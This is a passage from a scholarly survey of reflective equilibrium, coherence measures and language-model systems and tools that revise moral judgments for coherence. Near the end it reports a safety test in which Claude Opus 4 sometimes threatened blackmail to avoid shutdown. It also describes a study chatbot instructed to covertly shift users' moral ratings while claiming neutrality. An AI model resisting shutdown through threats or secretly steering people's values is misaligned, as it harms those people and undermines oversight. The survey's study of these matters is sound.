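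Beisbart and Brun reply to Brandt that only some of the commitments in the final state need independent credibility, since the process may remove the rest. They also think that a normal person's sense of which commitments are credible tracks their actual credibility reasonably well, and that everyone except a sceptic has to assume something like this. This is a fair defence of ordinary people's starting points. But Kelly and McGrath's killer isn't a normal person in this sense, and the condition requires only that *some* of her commitments be credible. If she also believes that promises bind and that cruelty is wrong, she may satisfy it while keeping her worst judgment. To exclude her, the condition would have to require that the credible commitments support that judgment.

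The reply also assumes, as Beisbart and Brun openly state, that coherence can raise credibility to the level justification requires even when no single commitment comes close to it. The robbery example shows that this can happen. Formal epistemologists have studied whether it happens generally, but their results are mostly discouraging.

### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, ask whether more coherent information is always more credible, other things being equal. They show that this cannot be true if the information comes from independent and partly reliable sources and can contain any number of items, and if a ranking orders all sets of items by their coherence.

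A small example shows why. Take two sets of three judgments, X and Y. Before anyone reports on them, the probability that all three are true is 0.1 for both sets. They differ in how the rest of the probability is spread. In X the judgments tend to be false together, while in Y usually exactly two are false. A separate source then endorses each judgment. Let *x* be the probability that a source endorses a false judgment divided by the probability that it endorses a true one, so a lower *x* means a more reliable source. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the probabilities that none, one, two or three judgments are false, the probability that all three are true after the endorsements is

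a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if x = 0.2 | All true, if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

Y is more likely than X to be entirely true when the sources are good, and less likely when they are poor, with the order changing at x = 1/3. A coherence ranking depends on how the judgments are related and not on who endorsed them, so it stays the same whether the sources are good or poor. Ranking either set above the other therefore fails to match which is more likely to be true for some sources, and calling them equally coherent fails for both good and poor sources. In each comparison the two sets have the same starting probabilities and the same sources, so differences in these can't explain the failure.

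Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* gives a different proof of a conclusion similar to Bovens and Hartmann's, and shows that neither result implies the other. He reports an emerging consensus that coherence cannot be a guide to truth unless the sources are individually credible and collectively independent. Both results hold even when the sources meet these conditions.

These theorems rule out a general ranking by coherence that always agrees with the ranking by probability, though someone could avoid them by leaving pairs such as X and Y unranked. Coherence can still be valuable, since three witnesses who agree about Smith are better evidence than one. Poston (2021) argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that the theorems have limited importance for epistemology. But they count against treating a coherence score as an estimate of how likely a view is to be true. Neither Thagard and Verbeurgt's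 sum of satisfied constraints nor Betz's mutual coherence contains a term for the reliability of the judgments it compares. The weight of faithfulness in the achievement function comes closest, if one reads it as a measure of how far the agent should trust her starting point, but it applies equally to every initial commitment.

### Moral judgments as witnesses

Coherence is evidence of moral truth only if a person's judgments are somewhat reliable and somewhat independent. Reliability is hard to establish because nobody has a separate way to check moral judgments against the moral facts, as one can check a witness against a security camera. A person can discard judgments she has reason to distrust, such as those that serve her interests. The remaining judgments may be more reliable as a group, but she still doesn't know how reliable they are.

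Independence is an easier problem. A person's judgments about the judge and the bridge may both come from a rule her parents taught her, in which case their agreement with s4 is little more evidence for it than her parents' word. Rawls's 1951 ban on judgments reached by consciously applying a principle removes part of this dependence, but not the effects of an upbringing she no longer remembers.

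Reflection makes a person's judgments more dependent on one another. After Holyoak and Simon's students had decided the Quest case, their opinions on separate points resembled the testimony of witnesses who had talked to each other. The fit between a person's judgments after she has reached equilibrium is therefore weaker evidence than an equal fit among judgments she recorded beforehand. This justifies faithfulness to initial commitments without appealing to conservatism, since the initial judgments provide most of the evidence.

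Agreement among different people could be better evidence, but real people share teachers and traditions, and a tradition can mislead all its members in the same way.

### Justification, truth and understanding

A defender can also reject the demand that an equilibrium be likely to be true. Beisbart and Brun point out that a claim can be justified for one person while others know that it is false. This seems right for a gambler who has never learned probability theory, but much less plausible for the random killer. Someone could insist that she too is justified and that people recoil because her belief is false and dangerous. But then her being justified gives nobody else a reason to take her view seriously, and those who wanted a method for settling moral questions will see this as a failure.

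Beisbart and Brun's main reply is that reflective equilibrium provides the justification appropriate to *understanding* a subject through a theory, which differs from the kind that knowledge requires. Past scientific theories can give some understanding although they are false, and a theory can lose precision to cover more cases without becoming worse overall. Tersman instead takes reflective equilibrium to be about when moral beliefs are justified, given the aim of finding the truth. The impossibility results and the doubts about independence apply fully if Tersman is right, but they matter less if Beisbart and Brun are, because truth is then only one of several goals.

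Dellsén's model fits the second view well, since a person can use a theory to understand a subject while thinking the theory probably false. He mostly has in mind acceptance in the context of understanding, although he says that little would change if the method aimed at truth instead. The difference matters when someone has to act. Suppose a magistrate with the credences in the table must judge a bystander who diverted the trolley. She accepts s4, which condemns him, but her credence that he did nothing wrong is 0.58. If she convicts him on the basis of s4, she punishes a man who she thinks probably did nothing wrong. If she follows her credences and lets him go, her equilibrium has helped her understand the case without deciding it.

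The random killer is also a problem for the appeal to understanding. A theory that requires occasional murder might unify her judgments and help her see how they fit together, but this would be an understanding of her own outlook. To give her an understanding of morality, the theory would need some connection to morality beyond her conviction, which raises the question of initial credibility again.

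## Language models that revise judgments for coherence

In the models described so far, a person supplies the sentences, the links between them and the initial commitments or credences. This is slow, and her own views can influence the result. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can supply all three. It can produce verdicts on cases and reasons for them, answer questions about whether two sentences conflict, and assign a probability to each of its answers. Its answers often conflict with one another, so researchers have tried to correct them by making them more coherent.

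### The usual procedure and where it goes wrong

Most systems of this kind follow some version of five steps:

1. *Elicit judgments.* Ask the language model about each case and record how probable it makes each answer.
2. *Generate principles or reasons.* Ask it what would explain each answer or count against it.
3. *Score the links.* Ask it which of these sentences support or contradict each other, and how strongly.
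4. *Solve.* Let a separate program find the most coherent set of sentences.
5. *Update.* Replace the original answers with the ones in that set, or train the language model on them.

The program in step 4 often solves a *weighted maximum satisfiability* problem (MaxSAT). Each sentence and each compound, such as "if s4, then not s2", has a weight. The program looks for the assignment of true and false to the sentences that satisfies the greatest total weight. Unlike a link in Thagard and Verbeurgt's networks, a compound can connect three or more sentences.

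Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.9 to s1, 0.8 to s2, 0.85 to s3 and 0.6 to the principle s4. It also correctly answers that s4 implies s1, s3 and the negation of s2. One way to turn probabilities into weights is to take the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives 1.39 for s2 and 0.41 for s4. The solver cannot keep both s2 and s4, so it rejects the principle, which has the lower weight, and keeps all three judgments about cases.

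Small errors in the earlier steps can change this result. If a different wording of s4 raises its probability to 0.85, its weight rises to 1.73 and the solver gives up s2 instead. If the language model generates four versions of s4 and the system treats them as separate principles, each with a probability of 0.6, their combined weight is 1.62 and the solver gives up s2, although nothing new supports the principle. If the language model misses the conflict between s2 and s4, the solver accepts all four sentences and gives a contradictory view a perfect score. Training on any of these results makes the mistake harder to find, because the model's later answers will agree with the mistake.

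### Consistency and accuracy

The first systems dealt with factual or artificial questions. In 2022, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson studied why language models contradict themselves. They trained models on artificial texts by simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs. The models ended up with roughly the majority view on each sentence, and so with inconsistent combinations like the three people's majority view about the bridge. Betz and Richardson then had the models train themselves further, in a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium, and their judgments became less incoherent.

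In the same year, Jaehun Jung and colleagues introduced *maieutic prompting* for true-or-false questions that require common sense. The language model explains why a statement might be true and why it might be false, and does the same for each explanation. A MaxSAT solver chooses the most consistent combination of explanations from the resulting tree. This raised accuracy by up to 20% over earlier prompting methods.

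REFLEX, a system by Nora Kassner and colleagues (2023), builds a belief graph by asking a language model what would support each possible answer to a question. A solver then minimizes contradictions in the graph. Consistency improved by 8 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy stayed about the same.

The REFLEX result is unsurprising, because dropping either of two conflicting answers restores consistency, even if the dropped answer is true. Accuracy improves only if the solver tends to drop false answers, which requires the language model to be more confident in its true answers than in its false ones.

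### Delphi's verdicts and principles

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments about everyday situations. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On new examples from the same collection, it chose the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. Because moral judgments have no answer key like those of factual benchmarks, "correct" here means agreeing with the people who supplied the judgments, and the figure doesn't measure consistency or moral truth.

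Jiang and colleagues compare training on people's verdicts with Rawls's 1951 procedure, and note that Rawls later added constraints from principles. They acknowledge that the original Delphi, which learned only from verdicts, sometimes gives inconsistent answers.

A later version of the project, the hybrid system in Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, adds explicit moral principles and combines them with learned judgments through constraint solving. This comes closer to Rawls's idea of working from both ends, because a principle can count against a verdict. For example, suppose a system of this kind approves of killing a bear to please a child with a probability of 0.55, which gives the verdict a weight of 0.2. A principle against killing for amusement, with a weight of 1, would reverse it. If the probability were 0.9,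 the verdict would have a weight of 2.2 and would stand.

But overriding a principle in one case is different from revising it. Someone whose principle repeatedly gives unacceptable verdicts will want to reword it, as the teacher did when she narrowed her rule about inborn traits. A constraint solver, like the agent in the optimization model, can adopt a narrower principle only if someone has already written one.

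*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) applies weighted MaxSAT to verdicts in online comments about whether someone behaved badly. It treats each comment as the testimony of a witness with a certain credibility. Comments that score highly on justification and deliberation have more influence on the facts, and those that score highly on ethical principles and fairness have more influence on the values. This may be better than counting votes, but the system makes a crowd's judgments coherent, not the language model's own. Like the robbery witnesses, the commenters also need to be independent, which is hard to guarantee when they can read earlier comments.

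### Coherence graphs built by language models

Researchers have almost always built coherence networks by hand. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models can build them. They generated 76 artificial networks, so that the correct answers were known, and wrote 5 to 23 sentences to fit each one. For example, "the living room is hot" contradicts "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", fits with "the living room is bright and the bedroom is cold", and is unrelated to "the kitchen is bright". The language models received only the sentences and had to classify each pair by these three relations.

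About 20% of pairs had a link in the sparse networks, and about 73% in the dense ones. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of six of the nine language models when the sentences contained no uncertainty.

| Language model | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.47 |
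| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The scores for sparse networks are less impressive than they look. Huntsman and Thomas use a micro-averaged F1 score, which equals the share of pairs that a language model labels correctly if it covers all three relations, as their description suggests. A model that called every pair unrelated would then score about 0.8 on the sparse networks, more than GPT-4o did. The dense networks are a better test, and even o1-mini mislabeled roughly a third of their pairs. But these language models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

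An optimizer can find the best division of a network this small exactly, so any remaining errors come from the links. Even a language model that always judged consistency correctly might draw the wrong links. Huntsman and Thomas compared ChatGPT 4's ratings with a network that earlier researchers had built for the USS *Vincennes* incident of 1988, when a captain had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a hostile F-14 or an airliner. In the researchers' network, the claims that the aircraft was an F-14 and that it was taking off were inconsistent for technical reasons, but ChatGPT 4 rated them as consistent. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, counts this as an improvement.

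It is an improvement for deciding whether both claims can be true. But the trolley network also needed a negative link between s4 and s5 because, although compatible, they compete to explain the same judgments. A language model that scored only consistency would omit this link. The network would then never favour keeping all three judgments and rejecting s4, however firmly the agent held those judgments.

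Huntsman also applied the procedure to real arguments. A language model extracts the most important propositions from a text and builds a network from them, usually 25 to 50 times. An optimizer then divides the median network.

One of Huntsman's examples is the Melian Dialogue, in which Athenian envoys demand that the island of Melos submit. With 12 propositions, the best division put the Athenians' warning that hope is unreliable on the Melian side, and the Melians' warning that aggression would make enemies for Athens on the Athenian side. Huntsman considers both placements significant in light of later history. In his larger version, with 20 propositions, each corresponding warning is on the side that gave it. The result depends on how the language model divided the text into sentences, and the optimizer can't correct for that.

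The mirror-image problem remains, so Huntsman uses an outside fact to choose between the two sets of claims. In his analysis of the televised meeting between the US and Ukrainian presidents in February 2025, he accepts the set that includes Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory since 2014. When no such fact is available, he leaves the choice to the user.

### Internal coherence maximization

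Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without most explicit links. In their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), a language model labels a set of claims as true or false without any help from people and then trains on its own labels. If xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ its label and D the whole set of labelled claims, the score of the set is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D).

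The sum measures *mutual predictability*, meaning how well the language model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths question both labelled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two.

The search for a good set of labels starts by randomly labeling a few claims, typically eight. The program then picks a claim, gives it the label that the language model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the new set if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the new set, but less often as the search goes on.

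An example from Wen and colleagues shows how the two terms work together. One pair of claims is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. A second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Calling only one claim in each pair true is enough to avoid contradiction, so avoiding contradiction alone would allow lying and correct code to be the harmless options. Mutual predictability favours honesty and correct code because these labels fit a single concept of harmlessness that the language model has already learned.

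Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models that had been trained only to predict text. The tasks were checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K), identifying true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test questions. CCS is an earlier method that searches a model's internal activations for a pattern that satisfies logical consistency.

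| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Training on the correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Training on human annotators' labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

Most of these gains in accuracy come from mutual predictability. Without the penalty for contradictions, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim. Such labels are perfectly predictable from one another but don't distinguish true claims from false ones.

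Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic model assigned the scores, so this evidence is less independent than the benchmark results.

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the language model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance at predicting her preferences, because nothing in the language model connects good poetry with the sun. Presumably, if someone's considered moral judgments differed from those common in the training texts, ICM would likewise replace her concept of right and wrong with a more familiar one.

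ICM's mistakes are also likely to be systematic. Language models performed worse when Wen and colleagues gave them equally accurate labels with random errors instead of ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's wrong labels are consistent with one another, and a person checking them for coherence would find nothing unusual.

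### Why coherence can improve accuracy

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain these gains with a theory that they relate to formal work on reflective equilibrium. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + ...,

which is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to the whole set. Choosing the most coherent set therefore means choosing the most probable complete view, as Dellsén's Optimality Model does with a person's credences.

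The most coherent combination of answers can include answers that are not the most probable individually. In Qiu and colleagues' example, mayonnaise on both burgers and fries has a probability of 0.3, and four other combinations have 0.175 each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, although mustard is more popular on burgers (0.35 against 0.3) and ketchup is more popular on fries.

Qiu and colleagues' program searches for a coherent set of answers by repeatedly picking a question and having the language model answer it again, given its current answers to other questions. They tested it with a small Llama model on 100 maths problems at a time. With the best of four settings, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. On 200 problems that played no part in the search, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but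 identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers.

In early trials, some runs collapsed. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the search settling on highly coherent but inaccurate answers. They reduced the problem by making the program generate half of its new answers based on the initial examples instead of the latest ones. This plays much the same role as faithfulness in the optimization model.

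Qiu and colleagues also tested whether coherence could help detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to advanced maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones, and a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters judged them. When the small model rated each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. When the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems fitted together, the honest ones scored higher. The deceptive solutions were written on request, and the researchers don't know whether the method would catch other kinds of deception.

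Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Under strong assumptions, the bound is highest when the standard of coherence comes from the best available approximation to the process that produced the data, which in practice is a language model trained on a great deal of text. They add that this doesn't show coherence to be the best method in practice, and that they have not compared it directly with the alternatives.

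One objection is that the most coherent set of answers may be a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the language model has learned from a vast body of text, which makes most coherent falsehoods improbable. This reply is good for arithmetic, where true answers fit the rest of what people write better than false ones do, but weaker for morality. Qiu and colleagues say that people came to see slavery as wrong because it conflicted with new observations, and they give the idea of universal human rights as an example. But a defender of slavery, like the consistent racist, can simply reject that idea, which is easier than rejecting a measurement. If a language model were trained only on texts by defenders of slavery, their view might be the most coherent one by its standards.

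### Do stated principles predict verdicts?

Adjusting a language model's principles and verdicts to each other makes sense only if its stated principles are related to its verdicts. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) was an early study of this question. It gave Delphi standard ethics questionnaires because Delphi had learned only from particular situations, without being taught general principles. A questionnaire can show which principles a system's answers resemble, but testing whether those principles predict its verdicts requires further cases.

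A 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues compared the abstract principles that language models endorse with their judgments about concrete cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence of "moral hypocrisy", meaning gaps between the two. The language models in the study are now several generations old, so the gaps may have narrowed. Until someone repeats the comparison, a stated principle is weak evidence of how a language model will judge a new case.

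Yu and colleagues' results suggest that general moral concepts influence language models' moral judgments. In 14 models, they identified internal patterns that correspond to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and strengthening one of these patterns shifted the model's judgments in a predictable direction. But this doesn't show that a model can correctly state which considerations its judgments depend on. A system that asks a model for its principles might therefore make the judgments cohere with principles that had no part in producing them.

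### The missing loop

None of these systems implements reflective equilibrium in full, and no well-known system does. A complete system would produce its own verdicts on moral cases and its own principles, revise each in light of the other, and record its initial verdicts. ICM revises labels but does not produce principles. Huntsman's procedure sorts propositions without changing them, and a constraint solver like the hybrid Delphi's must be given its principles in advance.

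The full method has so far only been proposed. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023), Yi, Yao and colleagues suggested combining principles from ethical theory with values that language models learn from human judgments. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) maps each step of wide equilibrium onto the training of language models, including Daniels's independence constraint on background theories. That constraint would be particularly hard to satisfy, because a language model's background theories and moral judgments come largely from the same texts.

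*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts reflective equilibrium as an analogy for how training reconciles competing moral aims, but denies that optimizing a formally specified objective substantively revises principles and judgments. If this objection applied to all optimization, it would also count against Beisbart and colleagues' model, in which an agent does revise both by maximizing a score. It is more convincing when applied only to the scores that language models supply. Beisbart and colleagues' achievement function rewards a theory for implying many commitments with few principles, whereas mutual predictability and joint probability reward a set of verdicts for being what the training texts would lead one to expect. A widely shared prejudice can meet that standard as easily as a sound principle.

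## Tools for structured moral reflection

Although no well-known system carries out reflective equilibrium by itself, software might help people to do it. How much help they need depends partly on the size of the topic. Tanja Rechnitzer's application of the method to a precautionary principle, a rule about when to act against serious but uncertain harms, involves more than a hundred elements. If each element is a sentence that a person can accept, reject or leave open, there are more than 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets of commitments, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take about a trillion times the age of the universe.

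Local search avoids this problem because an agent with 100 sentences has only 200 single changes to consider at each step. But it often misses the global optimum, especially in large pools.

People have trouble with large topics too. Someone working through a hundred elements has to keep track of which judgments she has given up and which principles she has rejected and why, and each change may disturb something she settled earlier. Rechnitzer observed that the few published applications use a sketchy version of the method, simplify the case, cover only part of the method, or don't let readers follow the steps, though her own book is an exception.

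### Publishing the whole equilibrium

Articles and books present an argument in a fixed order, but an equilibrium is a network with no natural starting point. Philosophers therefore tend to publish fragments, and their readers have to trust that the rest exists and fits together. The main argument for digitising reflective equilibrium is that a person could store and publish the whole network.

Ordinary note-taking programs such as Obsidian, Logseq and Zettlr already support much of structured moral reflection. An author can write each judgment, principle or background theory as a note and link the notes that bear on one another. The author can also tag the commitments held at the start and those later dropped, and explain each change in a further note. If the notes are published, a reader who disagrees with one principle could copy them, replace that principle and see what else has to change.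 Specialists could each check the part they know about, which is easier than judging the coherence of everything at once. However, publishing the notes would also make the position easier to plagiarize, and current programs are not good at recording how ideas develop.

A more serious limitation is that a link records only that two notes are related. A principle with many links may have many judgments in its favour or many against it, and the program can't distinguish the two cases.

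A formal model does better here. Suppose the agent in the trolley example publishes her sentences, arguments, initial commitments and weights, so that anyone can repeat the calculation with Rethon. A critic who denies that diverting a trolley counts as killing removes the argument from s4 to the negation of s2. With the example's original four sentences and weights, the best state still has s4 as its only principle, but the agent now has no view on whether the bystander may divert the trolley. Nothing contradicts her earlier judgment that this is permissible, but she doesn't get it back because s4 does not imply it. The critic learns that the agent lost the judgment partly because of the disputed argument and partly because of how the model scores unexplained judgments.

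### Checking arguments with a proof assistant

In the optimization model, the modeller is responsible for the validity of every argument. A *proof assistant*, a program that checks formal proofs and can search for proofs and counterexamples, can do part of this work. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, use one to interpret arguments written in ordinary language. A person translates the premises and conclusion into logic, and the computer tests whether the conclusion follows. At first it usually doesn't, because people leave assumptions unstated. The person then looks for assumptions that make the argument valid without making it inconsistent or circular. She uses the definitions she settles on in the next argument, which may lead her to revise them.

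Suppose someone argues from s4 that the bystander may not divert the trolley. A proof assistant would find a counterexample, a situation in which diverting the trolley saves the five and kills nobody. She adds the premise that diverting it would kill the workman, and the argument becomes valid. But if she defines killing as causing a death intentionally, the new premise is false and s4 no longer rules out diverting the trolley. The proof assistant can confirm that both definitions are consistent, but it can't determine which one she should use.

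Fuenmayor and Benzmüller adopt two tests for such choices from Peregrin and Svoboda, who describe logical analysis as a search for reflective equilibrium. A translation should not make arguments valid that people recognize as incorrect, and it should make valid as many as possible of the arguments they recognize as correct. The narrow definition does badly on the second test because it blocks an inference most people would accept, that a careless driver who ran over a pedestrian killed him.

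Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use the term "reflective equilibrium" only as an illustration, because they want a clear rule for when the process should stop and Rawls's description has none. They hope to find one by treating interpretation as an optimization problem.

A related method, LogiKEy, also lets people revise the logic. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, describe four layers:

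1. a general logic, which stays fixed
2. a more specialized logic, such as one for reasoning about preferences
3. a theory of the field, such as property law
4. particular cases

If the result for a case is unsatisfactory, the researchers may change anything above the first layer. This returns the method to Goodman's original question of how to justify rules of inference.

Benzmüller and colleagues applied LogiKEy to legal disputes about who owns a wild animal. They represent a legal rule as a preference between values that holds under certain conditions. For instance, health outweighs freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed. Their method needs no numerical weights, and a value's priority can change from case to case, unlike the fixed weights in the achievement function. However, it requires expertise that few people thinking through a moral question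 can draw on. Two computer scientists worked with Bertram Lomfeld, the legal philosopher whose theory they were formalizing, and he judged whether the results were adequate.

### Proposed decision-support tools

Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah propose a tool for people without such training. Their *Reflective Pocket Negotiator* is a hypothetical extension of an existing program that helps people negotiate. The user first chooses whether a fair outcome is one that is proportional to what each side has invested, equally good for both, or better for the side in greater need.

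In the example that Jonker and colleagues describe, the user chooses the principle of need because the other party is worse off. The program then detects that he is steering towards equal benefits and has rejected an offer in his own favour. The user talks to him and realizes that the generous offer has hurt his pride, so she adds a side job that he can do for her, and the new deal satisfies both principles. She resolved the conflict herself by thinking of an option that had not yet been proposed. An agent in the optimization model cannot do this, because its sentence pool is fixed.

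*Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism*, a post on an online forum, proposes software for "normative maps". Users would enter moral theories, intuitions and the people they trust, with a degree of confidence in each. The software would flag conflicts, for example when someone who calls herself a utilitarian gives money to a less effective cause. It would also warn users when several opinions they rely on go back to one study and so may not be independent. The post also recommends that users commit to their degrees of confidence before they see what follows from them. Like the Reflective Pocket Negotiator, the maps are only a plan.

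### A session on the trolley cases

A tool built on the optimization model could combine several of these ideas. The user would first enter her judgments about the judge, switch and bridge cases, how sure she is of each, and what she wants a moral theory for. The tool would keep a dated record of her answers, because people's judgments can shift without their noticing.

Next, the tool would propose principles. A language model can easily produce s4, s5 and many others, but it may repeat a principle in different words or miss the most interesting one. The user has to decide which principles deserve consideration, and she should be able to add her own.

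The tool would then explain each conflict. Here it would report that s4 conflicts with s2 because diverting the trolley saves the five by killing the workman. Once the sentences and arguments are in a dialectical structure, a program can reliably find every contradiction in a pool of this size. Building the structure is less reliable because language models sometimes make mistakes about whether two sentences conflict, so the user should confirm each argument.

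The tool would calculate the best views under different weights instead of recommending one view. For the sentences s1 to s5, with the original squared measures and positive weights, the outcome depends only on which weight is smallest.

| Smallest weight | Principles in the best views | Judgment about the switch | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | s5 and s2 together | he may divert the trolley | having a single principle |
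| Faithfulness | s4, or s5 | he may not (s4), or no view (s5) | her initial judgment |
| Account | s4, or s5 | he may divert the trolley | a principle that implies this judgment |

Among the 36 sets of weights that Freivogel and Cacean used, each of the three weights is the smallest in nine, and two weights tie for smallest in the remaining nine. Trying many weights and counting the verdicts would therefore not settle the matter. But with the table, the user can answer a question about her priorities instead of an abstract one about numbers. If she wants her principles to account for her judgments, she can ignore the last row, which includes a view that combines s4 with s2 and so contradicts itself. She then has to decide whether she cares more about keeping her judgment about the switch or about having a single principle.

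The user has to choose the weights herself, but the tool can compare her choice with what she said at the start about the purpose of the theory. This can make it harder for her to pick weights just because they produce the verdict she already likes.

She should also test s5 on further cases. In the looping-track case, where one man's body stops the trolley, his death is a means of saving the others, so s5 forbids the bystander to divert it. If she thinks diverting the trolley here is no worse than in the ordinary switch case, she has a new conflict to resolve. With a hundred sentences, the tool could still show her conflicts and alternatives, but it could no longer guarantee that the views it showed were the best ones.

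### What user studies have tested

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested parts of such a session. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine people talked with a system designed to make them reflect. They discussed Moral Machine cases, in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another, for about 18 minutes on average. Participants also gave verdicts on 50 cases, and the system's model of each person predicted 65% of these verdicts correctly, compared with 53% for a baseline system.

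This result is uncertain because there were only nine participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 4 to 27 percentage points. It suggests that a structured conversation helps a program learn what someone thinks, but prediction accuracy doesn't measure whether the conversation improved anyone's thinking. Participants agreed with one another only moderately, which is a reason to model each person separately.

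*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) studies personal decisions rather than moral principles. Participants first wrote down their thoughts without help, then talked to one of two chatbots. Both ran on the same language model, but only one adapted the conversation to a profile of the user. Participants rated how well the chatbot had deepened their reflection and brought together the perspectives of "head, heart, and gut". The unaided first phase usefully records where each person started. But comparing two chatbots can't show whether either is better than thinking alone. People may also feel that they have reflected deeply when they have only become more confident.

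Another study of personal decisions, *Why This and Not That?* (2026), used an agent that declined participants' requests for advice. The researchers ran the language models on their own servers to keep participants' reflections private. A tool for moral reflection would need similar protection, since it would hold a detailed record of a person's convictions and doubts.

A chatbot that declines to give advice can still influence people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position". It was also told to raise people's ratings of an immoral act if they were below 5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and to lower them if they were above 5, without openly asking anyone to change their rating. To lower ratings, it was to bring up mitigating factors through questions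 and comparisons. A reflection tool could have a similar influence by accident if it asked harder questions about one principle than about its rivals. Its designers could reduce this risk by publishing its instructions and having it look for counterexamples to every principle under consideration.

None of the four studies tests a tool that proposes principles, shows how they conflict with the user's judgments and offers several equilibria. A good test would compare the tool's users with people who spend the same time writing down their reasons. It would record both groups' judgments before the session, immediately after it and some weeks later, and check whether people could correctly say what they had changed and why.

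### Training language models as a search for equilibrium

Companies as well as individuals can use tools for moral reflection. Those that train language models have to reconcile principles with verdicts on cases, and in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* the philosopher Matthew Brophy interprets the whole training process this way. The texts a model first learns from correspond to unfiltered moral opinions. The examples and human ratings used in later training correspond to considered judgments, and the model's resulting tendencies correspond to principles. Written guidelines correspond to background theories. Testers who try to make the model misbehave provide counterexamples. In one such test, Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, sometimes threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.

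This comparison has two weaknesses. Brophy lists a company's guidelines among both the principles and the background theories, but a document can't give itself the independent support that Daniels required of background theories. The blackmail is also unlike a considered judgment. The teacher had a reason to narrow her rule when she found that she could not excuse the violent boy, but nobody takes a language model's blackmail as a reason to weaken the rule against blackmail. The relevant judgment is the developers' judgment about the model's behaviour, and Brophy accepts that the developers do the reflecting.

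His practical proposals don't depend on the comparison. He objects that developers often treat their guidelines as fixed. He wants repeated conflicts between guidelines and cases to trigger a review led by people. A score for how well a model's verdicts, principles and background theories fit together would show when a review is due, though he warns that it may oversimplify moral theories.

In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi treat optimization only as an analogy to reflective equilibrium. They suggest a test in which developers would give a model a series of similar cases and see where its verdict changes. For example, a model that acts as a legal adviser might break a client's confidence to prevent an imminent attack but not in response to a vague and distant threat. The developers could then ask whether they agree with that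 threshold, and revise the training or the guidelines if they don't.

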